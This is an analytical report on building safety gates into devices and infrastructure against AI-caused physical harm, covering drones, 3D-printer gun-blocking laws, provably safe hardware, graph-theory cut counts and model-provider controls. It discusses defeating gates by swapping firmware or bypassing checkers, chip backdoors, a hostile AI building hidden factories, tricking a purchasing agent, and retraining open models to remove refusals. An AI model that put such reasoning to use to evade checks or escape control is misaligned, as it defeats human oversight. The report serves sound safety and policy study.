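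DJI's decision supports the idea that a gate in a device lasts only while someone has a duty to keep it or an interest in keeping it. DJI had no such duty, and once the authorities supplied their own maps, maintaining a stricter private system brought work and complaints. US officials were threatening to ban its drones over security concerns, which gave DJI some reason to look cautious, but not enough to keep the system. Outsiders can't be sure how DJI weighed these reasons.

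Banknote detection also rests on voluntary agreements, and copier makers gain little from it. It has lasted because central banks want it and do much of the work. A control can therefore last even if manufacturers have little interest in it, as long as another party wants it and keeps paying attention to it.

An app update also changed the drones that people already owned. A manufacturer that can update its devices remotely can quickly add or remove a gate on all of them.

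### State laws on 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer builds solid objects from digital designs, usually in layers of plastic. Lieb's *N.Y. bill would require 3-D printers to be sold with tech* cites an industry estimate that the number of printers worldwide rose from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Some cost only a few hundred dollars. Owners can use designs available online to print parts for a "ghost gun", which has no serial number for police to trace.

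Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to US federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but those figures don't show how many were 3D-printed. Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* cites a report by Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, that recoveries of 3D-printed guns across 20 cities rose by nearly 1,000% in five years, though a percentage that large can reflect a very small starting number.

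New York was the first state to pass a law on blocking. LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) records that the governor signed it on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. The text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, gives a working group of experts a year to recommend standards for software that checks each design before printing. The state then has nine months to issue rules. If the group finds that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state issues no rules unless the group later changes its view. The law also covers machines that carve objects out of a block of material.

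California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September 2026 and depends even more on other people's work. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard exists and shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements. A ban on selling printers that don't meet them starts a year later. If ASTM published in mid-2029, the ban might not start until mid-2032.

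The department can stop checking if ASTM has published no standard on the subject by 1 July 2029, so the ban may never take effect. ASTM had none when lawmakers added this condition in August 2026, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*.

Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. They required manufacturers to certify each model, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). Lawmakers removed those requirements but also removed an exemption for industrial printers, so the final law may cover more kinds of machine.

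The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have set a still harder standard, requiring blocking features that even "a user with significant technical skill" couldn't defeat. BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists the bill as dead from 12 March. The state instead passed HB 2320, which Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* describes as a bill about intent that barely affects normal printing. Colorado's new law similarly punishes people who knowingly print guns or gun parts, and puts no requirements on the printer.

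### Can software recognise a gun part?

People who design guns for printing have no reason to mark their files, so a detector has to work from the shape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that detectors can't do this reliably. EFF (2026) says users can easily alter a design so it no longer matches a known file. A stricter detector would catch more altered designs but would also block more harmless objects. Rory Mir of the EFF told Lieb that some pipes resemble gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hook might resemble a part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

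Supporters reply that shape recognition already works in industry. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops the technology, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and ready for this use. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the method he describes compares structure and dimensions, so it doesn't need an exact copy of a known file. Supporters also don't claim that a detector would catch everything. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) says the June version of the state's bill called for limits on both missed detections and false alarms, and expressly ruled out requiring a perfect detection rate.

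Even an accurate detector could cause serious problems with false alarms, because almost all print jobs are harmless. Suppose one job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and the detector catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. In a million jobs, it would block 99 of the 100 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. Nobody knows the real proportions, but a tolerable detector would need a very low rate of false alarms. A public test on a realistic mix of print jobs would do more to settle the dispute than assurances from either side.

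Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the New York and California legislation but "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to change their designs or print elsewhere. Supporters answer that a block can be useful even if it doesn't stop determined people. Farrar says in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that they are betting the added difficulty will discourage most would-be makers.

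Friction might stop some of the teenagers in Everytown's examples, though an 18-year-old in San Jose with 27 finished or nearly finished guns was evidently willing to put in effort. It would be less effective against people who make guns to sell, since they have more to gain from finding another way to make them.

### Who controls the printer's software?

In 3D printing, a program called a slicer divides the design into layers and converts them into instructions, which the printer's firmware (its built-in software) carries out. Many hobbyists replace the firmware with free, open-source versions such as Marlin and Klipper, which anyone can modify. An owner can therefore remove a check in the firmware by installing a version without it.

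The version of the California bill that the Assembly passed in May made disabling the check a misdemeanour. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports the EFF's argument that this would effectively criminalise open-source firmware. The bill's defenders could reply that the offence required intent to make guns, so changing firmware to get smoother prints would not have been a crime. The June version also allowed designs compatible with open-source software if they were as hard to defeat as other designs.

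That answers the objection about criminal liability better than the practical one. A manufacturer that has to show its block is hard to bypass has a strong reason to lock the firmware, or to make the printer accept only files from its own slicer. Owners could lose the freedom to modify their machines even if nobody accuses them of a crime. EFF had warned that the bill would reduce consumer choice. If the check ran on a remote server, users would also have to send their designs to someone else. Fabbaloo notes that some manufacturers legally have to work offline.

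The final law drops the misdemeanour and regulates only sales, so it doesn't stop an owner from replacing the firmware later. This addresses much of the open-source objection, but a hobbyist may be able to remove the control in an evening. The Department of Justice could still write requirements that push manufacturers towards locked machines.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that the law also doesn't apply to printers people already own. The ban's wording seems to cover selling an old printer without blocking technology, but an owner can keep using one for as long as it works. Farrar expects manufacturers to include blocking everywhere because New York and California are such large markets, but that would affect only new machines.

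### When a built-in control lasts

A control is easier to introduce when only a few companies make the device, but it may not last. Central banks needed agreements with only a few companies to get controls into copiers. In the drone market, one company's decision removed the control for a large share of users. 3D printers are harder to cover because there are many makers, and hobbyists can build their own from ordinary parts and free software.

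Built-in controls work much better when an exact rule can define what to block. A detector can find a watermark, and a drone can compare its position with a map, but no short rule separates every gun part from every pipe or hook. A law can give manufacturers a reason to install a detector, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. Formally verifying the device's gate wouldn't solve this problem either, because proving that the check always runs doesn't determine which shapes it should block. Benchtop DNA synthesizers are easier to gate in this respect because they work from strings of letters.

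People will defend a control for longer if it rarely inconveniences honest users. Hardly anybody misses the ability to copy banknotes, but DJI's restrictions affected pilots who had permission to fly. A 3D printer that rejected one harmless part in a hundred would regularly annoy its owner, giving even people with no interest in guns a reason to look for other firmware. Guides to removing the block would then spread among people with innocent motives, and anyone who wanted to print a gun could use them too.

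A legal duty would have prevented DJI from choosing to drop its restrictions, but such a duty constrains companies better than it constrains owners. Few people change the software in an office copier, so an agreement with the manufacturer covers nearly every machine for its whole life. Where owners routinely change the software, as with 3D printers, a duty on the manufacturer ensures only that the control is there when the machine is sold.

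## The proposal to build a verified gate into every dangerous device

A built-in check would be much harder for owners to remove if the device couldn't work without it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes putting hardware of this kind in any equipment that could do very serious damage, including DNA synthesizers, drones, AI chips and the factories that make them. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro founded Beneficial AI Research, which works on AI safety.

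This proposal is the most ambitious answer to the growing number of ways AI can cause physical effects, because it would put a gate in every dangerous device. If the number of drones grew tenfold, the number of gates would too.

### An attack with a gate at every stage

Tegmark and Omohundro take their main example from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. In it, terrorists use a very capable AI system to design a deadly virus and plan how to make it. They hire a laboratory to synthesize the DNA and put it into a protein shell. AI-controlled drones release the virus over a crowded area, and AI accounts on social media then spread the terrorists' message.

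Under the proposal, the group would face obstacles before it had a design. Data-centre chips would run only programs with a safety certificate, and factories would sell only chips with such checks built in. The design model would produce only molecules it could prove safe for humans. If the group got a design elsewhere, the laboratory's DNA synthesizer wouldn't make it without a proof of safety, and the drones wouldn't fly without one. The social media accounts would have to prove that a human was behind them, but this check would come after the virus had been released.

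The attack needs a design, the DNA and a means of release, so blocking any one of them stops it. If the group had a one in ten chance of finding an ungated route at each stage, and the chances were independent, it would have a one in a thousand chance of getting through all three.

That figure overstates how well the scheme would work, because a determined group would keep looking for a gap instead of trying once, and some stages have substitutes. The group might use a known pathogen instead of a new design, and a person could do the drone's job. DNA synthesis is much harder to replace, so most of the protection in this example comes from the synthesizer's gate.

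The gate on chips would have the largest side effects. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs it lets through will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They want AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached. A chip that ran only those programs couldn't run today's language models.

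Gates on synthesizers and drones don't have this drawback, since they check the request and not the system that produced it. In online comments from 2024, Omohundro emphasised this version, in which an AI system must prove that its proposed action or control program meets the safety requirements.

### How a provable contract works

Tegmark and Omohundro call the gate inside each device a "provable contract". The name comes from smart contracts, but a provable contract controls a physical action, such as starting a synthesis run, instead of a payment.

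The device stores a rule written in a formal language. Anyone who wants the device to act sends it the proposed action with a proof that the action meets the rule. A small program checks the proof, and the device acts only if the proof is valid. An AI system may write the proof, but it may not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

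Some rules require a signature instead of a proof of harmlessness. For DNA synthesizers, Omohundro suggested in the 2024 discussion that a governing body could sign each sequence it considers safe. The body would calculate the signature from the sequence and a secret key. The synthesizer would hold a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but not create one. Changing a single letter of the sequence would invalidate the signature. To get a forbidden sequence made, an AI agent would have to steal the secret key, break the cryptography, or persuade the signatories to approve it.

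The owner could also try to open the machine and bypass the checker. To prevent this, the secure hardware would erase its secret keys if its sensors detected signs of tampering, such as changes in temperature, pressure or magnetic field. Erasing the keys stops the machine only if it needs them to operate, for example to decrypt the software that runs its pumps. If the checker only closed a switch, the owner could wire around it.

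Phones already have some of this technology. Apple's Secure Enclave keeps keys in a protected part of the chip, though without a mathematical proof that it can withstand every physical attack. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that erasing keys creates a new weakness, because an attacker who only wants to disable a machine could deliberately trigger the sensors.

A variation makes the device depend on a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens. A regulator could stop a group of AI chips by withholding their tokens. DJI's drones kept flying after the company withdrew its no-fly zones, but a device that needs tokens would stop if the issuer lost interest. The issuer would also become a chokepoint for every device it supplied, and an obvious target for attack.

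If all this works, the proof shows that a particular device acts only on requests that meet its rule, but not that the rule is right. A synthesizer could check signatures perfectly and still make a dangerous sequence that the governing body had signed by mistake. The proof also doesn't show that other synthesizers have gates.

Requiring a signature also gives the small committee that signs DNA sequences the power to cause a catastrophe. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid giving small groups such power, because AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. The contract could require signatures from several independent committees, and Tegmark and Omohundro propose higher-level contracts that specify how people may change a rule, for example by a vote. These measures make manipulation harder, but the protection still depends on people's judgement.

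### Cheaper proofs

In *Regulating AGI* (November 2025), Omohundro restated the proposal as an alternative to suing AI companies after something goes wrong. He argues that very capable AI systems could hide where they came from, which would leave victims with nobody to sue. He also rejects human approval of each action as too slow and too easy to manipulate. He wants people to write the rules and leave enforcement to provable contracts.

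He also puts less emphasis on controlling chips than the 2023 paper did. Small open models now run on ordinary computers, so people may be able to run whatever they like. But he writes that harm generally comes from what models do in the physical and social world. For example, drone and robot makers could block any AI system that lacks a reliable record of its origin.

AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. By 2025 the best result Omohundro cites was 92.2% on miniF2F, a different test based largely on mathematics competitions.

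Results for software are more relevant to gates. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate for automatically verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to produce verified code, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44% in Rust, a popular general-purpose language, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use to write proofs. These figures are from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

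Since a failed proof only leads to a refusal, better provers mostly make a gate less annoying to use. They also make it more practical to verify the gate's own software, which matters more for safety.

Omohundro describes two other advances that could help. The first is a family of techniques that compress a long proof into a very short certificate, which a cheap chip inside a device could check quickly. Some versions also hide the details, so a company could show that a process meets a rule without revealing the process. The second is using language models to translate manuals and textbooks into formal rules, which are typically four to ten times as long as the original.

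Such a translation can be accurate and still give the device a bad rule, if the manual was wrong or did not account for deliberate misuse. Tegmark and Omohundro want people, with help from AI, to stay in charge of writing the specification. Progress in theorem proving speeds up that part of the work much less.

### What engineers have verified

Most of the working examples are components that a gate could use. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes NOVA, a hypervisor that the company BlueRock specified and proved correct. A hypervisor keeps several operating systems separate on one computer, so a verified one could stop an agent's software from altering a gate on the same machine. The newsletter's writer recalls NOVA as one of the few industrial-scale verification successes he had heard of.

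In November 2025 Tegmark's team was working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is also starting with software, in cybersecurity. Both are sensible places to start because the rules are fairly exact and every part of the system is code, but a verified messaging app doesn't control a dangerous machine.

Aviation has an example much closer to a physical gate. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Their proof covered part of the problem, and they used simulations to examine some of the issues it had uncovered. They assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. So the guarantee covered a simplified version of events, even though the physics was well understood and the task was narrow.

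Verifying hardware can take a lot of computing. In a 2023 study, software needed seven and a half hours to prove that a circuit performed one kind of division correctly. The proof is needed only once, since it applies to every accurate copy of the circuit, but a whole device has many more parts. The proposal, also from 2023, lists among its open research problems a practical theory of verified hardware and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack.

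### Can a proof cover what a device does to the world?

Andrew Dickson made a detailed case against this kind of proposal in 2024, and Omohundro replied to him and to other critics. Dickson's main point was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked its landing software for internal bugs, but the check didn't cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk.

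The gap is much wider in biology. Dickson argued that proving a virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would prefer researchers to work out directly what could go wrong and why.

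Another critic pointed out that software has the same problem. A programmer might prove that a program never crashes, but a proof that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would have to cover every system the program might contact and every way each one could fail.

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design systems whose safety they can verify, so they don't have to verify whatever systems already exist. In his view, they also only have to prove that a system stays within certain bounds, not predict everything it will do.

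He gave the example of a weight bouncing on a spring. For a weight of mass m moving at speed v, on a spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x, the total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². This total stays constant, so we know without a simulation that the stretch can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight bounces. An engineer could use similar reasoning to limit a robot arm's movement, provided the gate also controls how much energy enters the system.

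No comparable equation exists for what a strand of DNA does to a person. Omohundro proposed being extremely conservative and refusing any sequence without a signature. He said formal methods might someday help determine which sequences are safe, but he did not make that part of the immediate proposal.

Someone defending the general approach pointed to a narrower rule, that a synthesizer provably can't make certain named pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. This would be a more rigorous version of the screening that DNA companies already do, and like that screening, it would be weak against dangerous sequences that nobody has listed. The narrower rule is still a useful gate, but it gives up much of what the 2023 paper promised, which was designs proven safe for humans.

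Omohundro also pointed to engineers' rules for building bridges. An AI system could prove that its bridge design follows every rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. A critic replied that those rules work because engineers want their bridges to stay up. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that followed every rule and still collapsed.

Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He wants formal models that cover every action a defined class of attacker could take. That is a much better standard, but somebody still has to define the class correctly, and a capable AI system would be unusually good at finding what they left out.

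He and Tegmark argue more generally that only proof can provide safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, and a powerful AI might find it. This is convincing for a machine that the axioms describe completely. But axioms about a virus or a city leave a lot out, so failing to prove safety may only show that the description is incomplete.

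### Does the machine match its proof?

Even a correct proof about a synthesizer's design may not apply to a particular machine built from it. Dickson noted that the machine could have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor, and that finding either might require taking the machine apart. He concluded that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection.

Tegmark and Omohundro had already considered part of this problem. They describe an attack in which somebody adds a hidden component to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the component until it opens a way past the chip's security. They propose verified factories, records that follow each chip from the factory onwards, and designs that make hidden changes easier to detect. These measures would replace some inspection, but they would also require gates throughout the supply chain.

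A chip can also malfunction without being sabotaged. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain memory cells over and over until nearby cells change their contents. A proof that assumes memory is reliable is still valid but wrong about the actual chip. Omohundro wants a model of the underlying electronics, and programs with proofs that they never access memory in a dangerous pattern. This would work for Rowhammer because researchers know about it. For undiscovered effects, he wants systems that people can update as knowledge improves.

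### Equipment that already exists

A new standard doesn't change machines already in use. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, expect AI to replace insecure software rapidly, but describe replacing insecure hardware as a much larger project. Omohundro conceded to Dickson that the transition "may involve great hardship and loss of life" while older systems remain open to attack. He suspects the big changes won't begin until AI has caused disasters.

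Suppose every new DNA synthesizer had a verified gate starting tomorrow, each machine lasted 15 years, and owners replaced the same number every year. After five years, two-thirds of the machines would still have no gate, which would leave many options for an attacker who needs only one.

Adding gates to old machines would provide limited protection. An older synthesizer doesn't need secret keys to run its pumps, so its owner could remove the gate and keep using the machine.

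The order in which equipment gets gates therefore matters a great deal. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, followed by the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains. Of these, nuclear weapons are the easiest to imagine with verified gates. They are kept at few sites, which already have guards, and their owners badly want to prevent unauthorised use, whereas a cheap synthesizer in a private laboratory has none of these advantages.

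### An AI system that builds its own equipment

One critic argued that even a complete set of gates on existing infrastructure would be only a partial solution. A hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, perhaps underground or off the planet, using machines that make more machines. None of that equipment would contain a gate unless the AI system included one.

Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His designs for a safe end state require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is highest before that is in place. He suggested that countries could watch for hidden AI systems with sensors that provably send no information unless they detect something specified in advance. That might make monitoring acceptable to governments with secrets to protect. He added that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

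The complete guarantee therefore depends on worldwide participation, which no proof can ensure. One country or company running powerful AI outside the system could be enough to defeat the guarantee. This seriously limits the claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI, since that path requires an agreement that nobody knows how to reach.

Gates on part of the world's equipment could still be worth having. An AI system trying to build its own factory would need machines, materials and energy, and for now it would have to get most of them from people. Gates on those purchases and on the machines themselves could slow it down or reveal what it was doing. How long the gates would remain useful depends heavily on robotics, because the critic's scenario requires robots that can start building without human help.

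Omohundro would like more time to prepare and signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he doubts a pause would last. He thinks it would have long-term value only if people used it to work out the components required for provable safety.

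## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Gating only part of the world's equipment helps most where a few control points cover many machines. The cases differ widely in how many machines each control point covers and in who can remove a gate once it is in place.

| Case | Growth in endpoints | Control points | Where the gate sits | Who can remove it | Can anyone reverse the effect? |
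|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | About 4,888 to 177,000 tools in 13 months | Each agent's host, and the service behind the tools | MCP supplies none; a host or service can add one | Whoever runs the host or service | Sometimes: a file may have a backup, but a sent email is gone |
| Robots and lab instruments | 4.66 million industrial robots, up 9% in a year; almost none reachable through MHS in August 2026 | One driver per device | The driver, or the machine's own controller | Usually the machine's owner | Not an injury or a spoiled sample |
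| Cloud laboratories | 15 organisations in 2025; a US bill would add five laboratories | One operator per laboratory; a handful serve outsiders | The operator's software | The operator | Only until the product leaves the laboratory |
| DNA synthesis | No count of benchtop machines | More than 700 providers; perhaps a few screeners for new machines | Before synthesis starts | A provider that no rule binds, or an owner who can tamper with a machine | Not after a release |
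| US share trading | No count; one algorithm can send 1,000 orders a second | Brokers, as a group | Between the client and the exchange | A broker, by breaking the rule | Rarely |
| Payments by agents | 47 to 1,578 payment servers in 13 months | Several for cards, one issuer for USDC, none for some smart contracts | Bank, card network, token issuer or wallet | The bank, the issuer or the wallet's owner | Cards usually; stablecoins no |
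| Small devices on the grid | More than 500,000 on one platform | One platform per fleet, plus manufacturers' servers | The platform, or a stop in the device | The platform's owner; for a mechanical stop, somebody at the machine | Power usually returns; damage may remain |
| Colour copiers | No good count | A few manufacturers | Inside the copier | The manufacturer | Partly, by seizing the notes |
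| Consumer drones | No good count | One dominant manufacturer | The flight software, until DJI replaced the block with a warning | The manufacturer, by an update | Not a collision |
| 3D printers | 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million | Many makers, plus home-built machines | None yet; two states may require one | The owner, by changing the firmware | Police can seize a gun but not undo a shooting |
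| Verified gates in devices (proposed) | Each new device would bring its own gate | One per device, plus whoever sets the rules | Sealed hardware | Nobody, if the seal works | Depends on the device |

The number of control points doesn't necessarily rise with the number of endpoints. The number of 3D printers rose about a hundredfold, but no single place to check their jobs emerged, while Kraken's half-million home devices take instructions from a single platform. Benchtop synthesizers could follow either pattern, depending on whether each machine needs clearance from an outside screener before it starts.

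In most of these cases, the people who can remove a gate are the ones it inconveniences. The gates at brokers and in copiers are less likely to be removed because an outside party wanted them.

How early a gate has to act depends on whether anyone can reverse the effect. A bank can let a doubtful card payment through because it can take the money back later. Nobody can recall a virus after its release, so the check has to come first. When AI agents pay in stablecoins, the transfers are harder to reverse than card payments, so there is more need to check them beforehand, but usually fewer parties can refuse them.

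### The fewest gates that would close every route

Graph theory, the mathematics of networks, gives an exact way to count the gates needed to prevent a harm. The AI system and the harm are the two ends of the graph, and each company, server, radio link and device that a command could pass through is a point between them. Two points are connected if one can pass a command to the other. The "minimum cut" is the smallest set of intermediate points whose removal leaves no path from the AI system to the harm. Placing a gate that never fails at a point blocks dangerous commands just as removing the point would.

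Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of paths that have no point in common. Such paths are independent routes, so we need as many gates as there are independent routes.

Suppose three operators control 10,000 devices, and every command has to pass through an operator. Three gates, one at each operator, cover every route. If 40 of the devices also accept commands directly over the internet, covering every route takes at least 43 gates, one for each operator and one for each open link. If all 10,000 devices had an open link, it would take 10,003 gates, or 10,000 if each gate sat inside the device, where both kinds of command arrive. The three operators could install their own gates in a few weeks, but altering 10,000 machines in other people's buildings could take years.

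The number of gates needed can also fall. If the three operators all sent their commands through one supplier's software, a single gate there would be enough. The new US policy on benchtop synthesizers is meant to create this kind of shared point.

Menger's theorem applies only to the routes in the drawing, and a drawing of the Polish power sites would probably have left out the route the attackers used. The calculation also assumes that gates always work.

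### When some gates are open

Suppose each of n independent routes has a gate, and each gate has a probability q of being open because somebody switched it off, put it in the wrong place or left a gap in its rules. If the gates fail independently, the chance that they are all shut is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, that chance is about 5% for five routes, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500.

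Someone searching for a gap needs only one open gate. With 500 routes, keeping the chance of any gap at 5% means each gate can be open only about one time in 10,000. Gates therefore have to become more reliable roughly as fast as the number of routes grows, which is much harder than installing a gate on every route.

A faulty command sent on a random route still has a 1% chance of meeting an open gate, whether there are five routes or 500, because an accident involves no search for an open one. The number of accidents therefore depends on the number of faulty commands. At 1%, about 100 out of 10,000 would get through. Knight Capital's router made 4 million trades through a single weakness it hit by accident. Many companies still limit how much an agent can do unattended. Stein cites a survey of organisations using agents in which 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person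 intervened. If companies relaxed that limit, accidents could become much more common even without any new routes.

An attacker also has to try routes to find an open one, and trying can get them caught. If they can't tell which gates are open and expect to be caught after five refusals, their chance of success is about 5% even with 500 routes. This is a strong argument for reporting refused DNA orders to the authorities. Reporting works less well against an AI agent that can make each attempt under a different name, so it depends on suppliers verifying their customers' identities.

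The formula needs two corrections. The first is that many harms take several steps, and an attacker has to find an opening at every step. If a harm takes three steps with 50 routes each, the chance of finding an opening at all three is about 6%, compared with 39% for a single step. With 500 routes at each step, it is still 98%. But if one of the three steps has only five routes, the chance is at most about 5%, however many routes the other two have. A defender with limited money should therefore spend most of it on the step with the fewest routes.

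The second correction is for gates that share code, which fail together. Suppose 500 gates run the same checking program, there is a 1% chance that the program has a flaw, and the gates fail only if it does. An attacker then has a 1% chance of finding a gap, compared with 99% if each gate had its own 1% chance of failing independently. But if the flaw exists, all 500 gates fail at once, and an attack that needs hundreds of machines becomes possible. When an attack must pass several gates in a row, shared code only hurts the defender. Three independent gates that each fail 1% of the time all fail together one time in a million, but three copies of the same flawed gate fail together one time in a hundred. Shared code is therefore a better choice for many machines that do the same job than for gates that one attack must pass in sequence.

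Nobody has measured q for any of these cases, and 1% may be very optimistic. Fewer than a tenth of known DNA providers visibly screen orders. At that level, an attacker can already expect to find one that doesn't screen, and adding more providers barely changes the attacker's chances.

### Do routes outrun gates, or do networks form hubs?

One view, which we can call dispersion, is that routes will multiply faster than gates because they take less work to create. A programmer can publish a new tool or driver in an afternoon, while a gate may need a law, an agreement among competitors or new hardware. The 36-fold growth in public agent tools and the slow progress of DNA screening since 2006 both fit this view.

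The opposite view, concentration, is that growing networks form hubs, and whoever controls the hubs can control the network. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) make this argument about the world economy in *Weaponized Interdependence*, in response to colleagues who thought globalisation had spread power across many countries and companies.

They describe several ways hubs form. New members of a network are more likely to connect to a member that already has many connections. A service also becomes more useful as more people join it, which is why a better rival to Facebook has trouble attracting anyone. Central members learn more from their many contacts, which gives others another reason to connect to them. After a while, leaving makes sense only if many others leave at the same time, so hubs tend to last.

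One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. Businesses built it for efficiency, but it gave governments two kinds of power. A government with authority over a hub like this can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut somebody off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To use these powers, the government also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States could watch a great deal of internet traffic because so much of it passed through American companies, but it had no legal means to make those companies exclude other countries.

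Some of the cases fit this argument well, because a few organisations can still watch or refuse a large share of the activity even though the number of users or tools has grown. Companies such as Google and PayPal publish less than 5% of public agent tools, but their tools account for more than half of the downloads. One stablecoin carries nearly all the value on x402, and a few American companies supply most DNA screening.

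But a hub can carry most of the activity and still be only one of many routes. Cutting a country off from SWIFT serves its purpose of hurting the country even if its banks can still move some money by slower means. A gate against a catastrophe has to prevent the act altogether. Suppose a hub handles 95% of traffic and the remaining 5% passes through 200 small services without gates. A gate at the hub would catch about 95% of accidents if they are spread like the traffic, but it would do little to stop somebody willing to try the small services.

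Much of the disagreement about whether routes to physical effects are dispersed or concentrated comes from this difference. Ordinary use is concentrated in hubs, so most accidents will happen there, but the routes available to somebody avoiding the hubs are dispersed.

Hubs also don't form everywhere. Farrell and Newman give the example of the oil market, which has so many buyers and sellers that it has no single point of control. More generally, they don't expect hubs where many suppliers sell a commodity that needs no shared network. 3D printers and pipetting robots are similar, because each works just as well without being connected to anyone else's. We should therefore expect hubs in payments, online services and fleets of grid devices, but not among stand-alone machines unless a law creates them.

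Using a hub as a gate can also drive people away from it. Farrell and Newman report that China reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States moved to cut off the Chinese company ZTE. Russian officials became interested in a blockchain-based payment system after Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT. American DNA screeners could meet the same reaction if foreign governments came to see them as a tool of US policy. Governments have much less reason to build an alternative to a gate that refuses only what nearly all of them want refused, such as smallpox DNA.

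### Control at the model provider

An agent's decisions come from a model that a company usually runs on its own servers, so the company can refuse a request or close an account before the agent reaches any tool, bank or machine. If only a few companies offered models capable of planning a certain attack, gates at those companies would cover every route to physical effects, including routes that don't exist yet.

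The provider also has better information than most other gates. A bank sees a payment and a driver receives a temperature setting, but a provider can see the user's instructions and much of what the agent did before, so it can more easily notice when several harmless-looking actions belong to one dangerous plan. This advantage disappears if the user divides the plan between providers, and it is weaker against scripts like QuEra's, which run without the model.

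Models can refuse some requests themselves. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), journalists at Fortune magazine tried to trick a purchasing agent built by Andon Labs. The agent refused to buy firearms and rejected another request that came with a forged letter on hotel notepaper. This was an informal test by about 25 people, and the account doesn't separate the effect of the model's training from that of the instructions Andon Labs gave it. The test shows that a model can refuse before any purchase is made, but it doesn't measure how often a determined person could get around the refusal.

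Relying on a few providers has the same drawback as sharing code between gates. Stein points out that many agents run on the same models, so a fault in one model affects every agent built on it. A single bad update could cause failures in many banks or power companies at once. Some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a small number of models.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem for this kind of control. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. No provider sees the requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals. These models have generally been some months behind the best closed ones, so when a closed model first gains a dangerous capability, its provider may be able to control access to that capability for only those months.

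Such a delay could still be valuable if people used it to install gates further along the route to physical effects, but the schedules in these cases are slow. The American DNA policy takes about eleven months from publication to full effect, and New York's law allows 21 months just to recommend and write rules for 3D printers. If open-weight models were nine months behind, they would catch up before either measure was in force.

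Two things reduce the risk from open-weight models. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people rent them from hosting companies, which can also refuse customers. Their lag behind closed models can also limit some harms. For example, a criminal with last year's model may not get far against a bank that defends itself with this year's. The lag doesn't help once an open-weight model can do a task of fixed difficulty, such as designing a known toxin, because later progress in closed models doesn't make that task harder.

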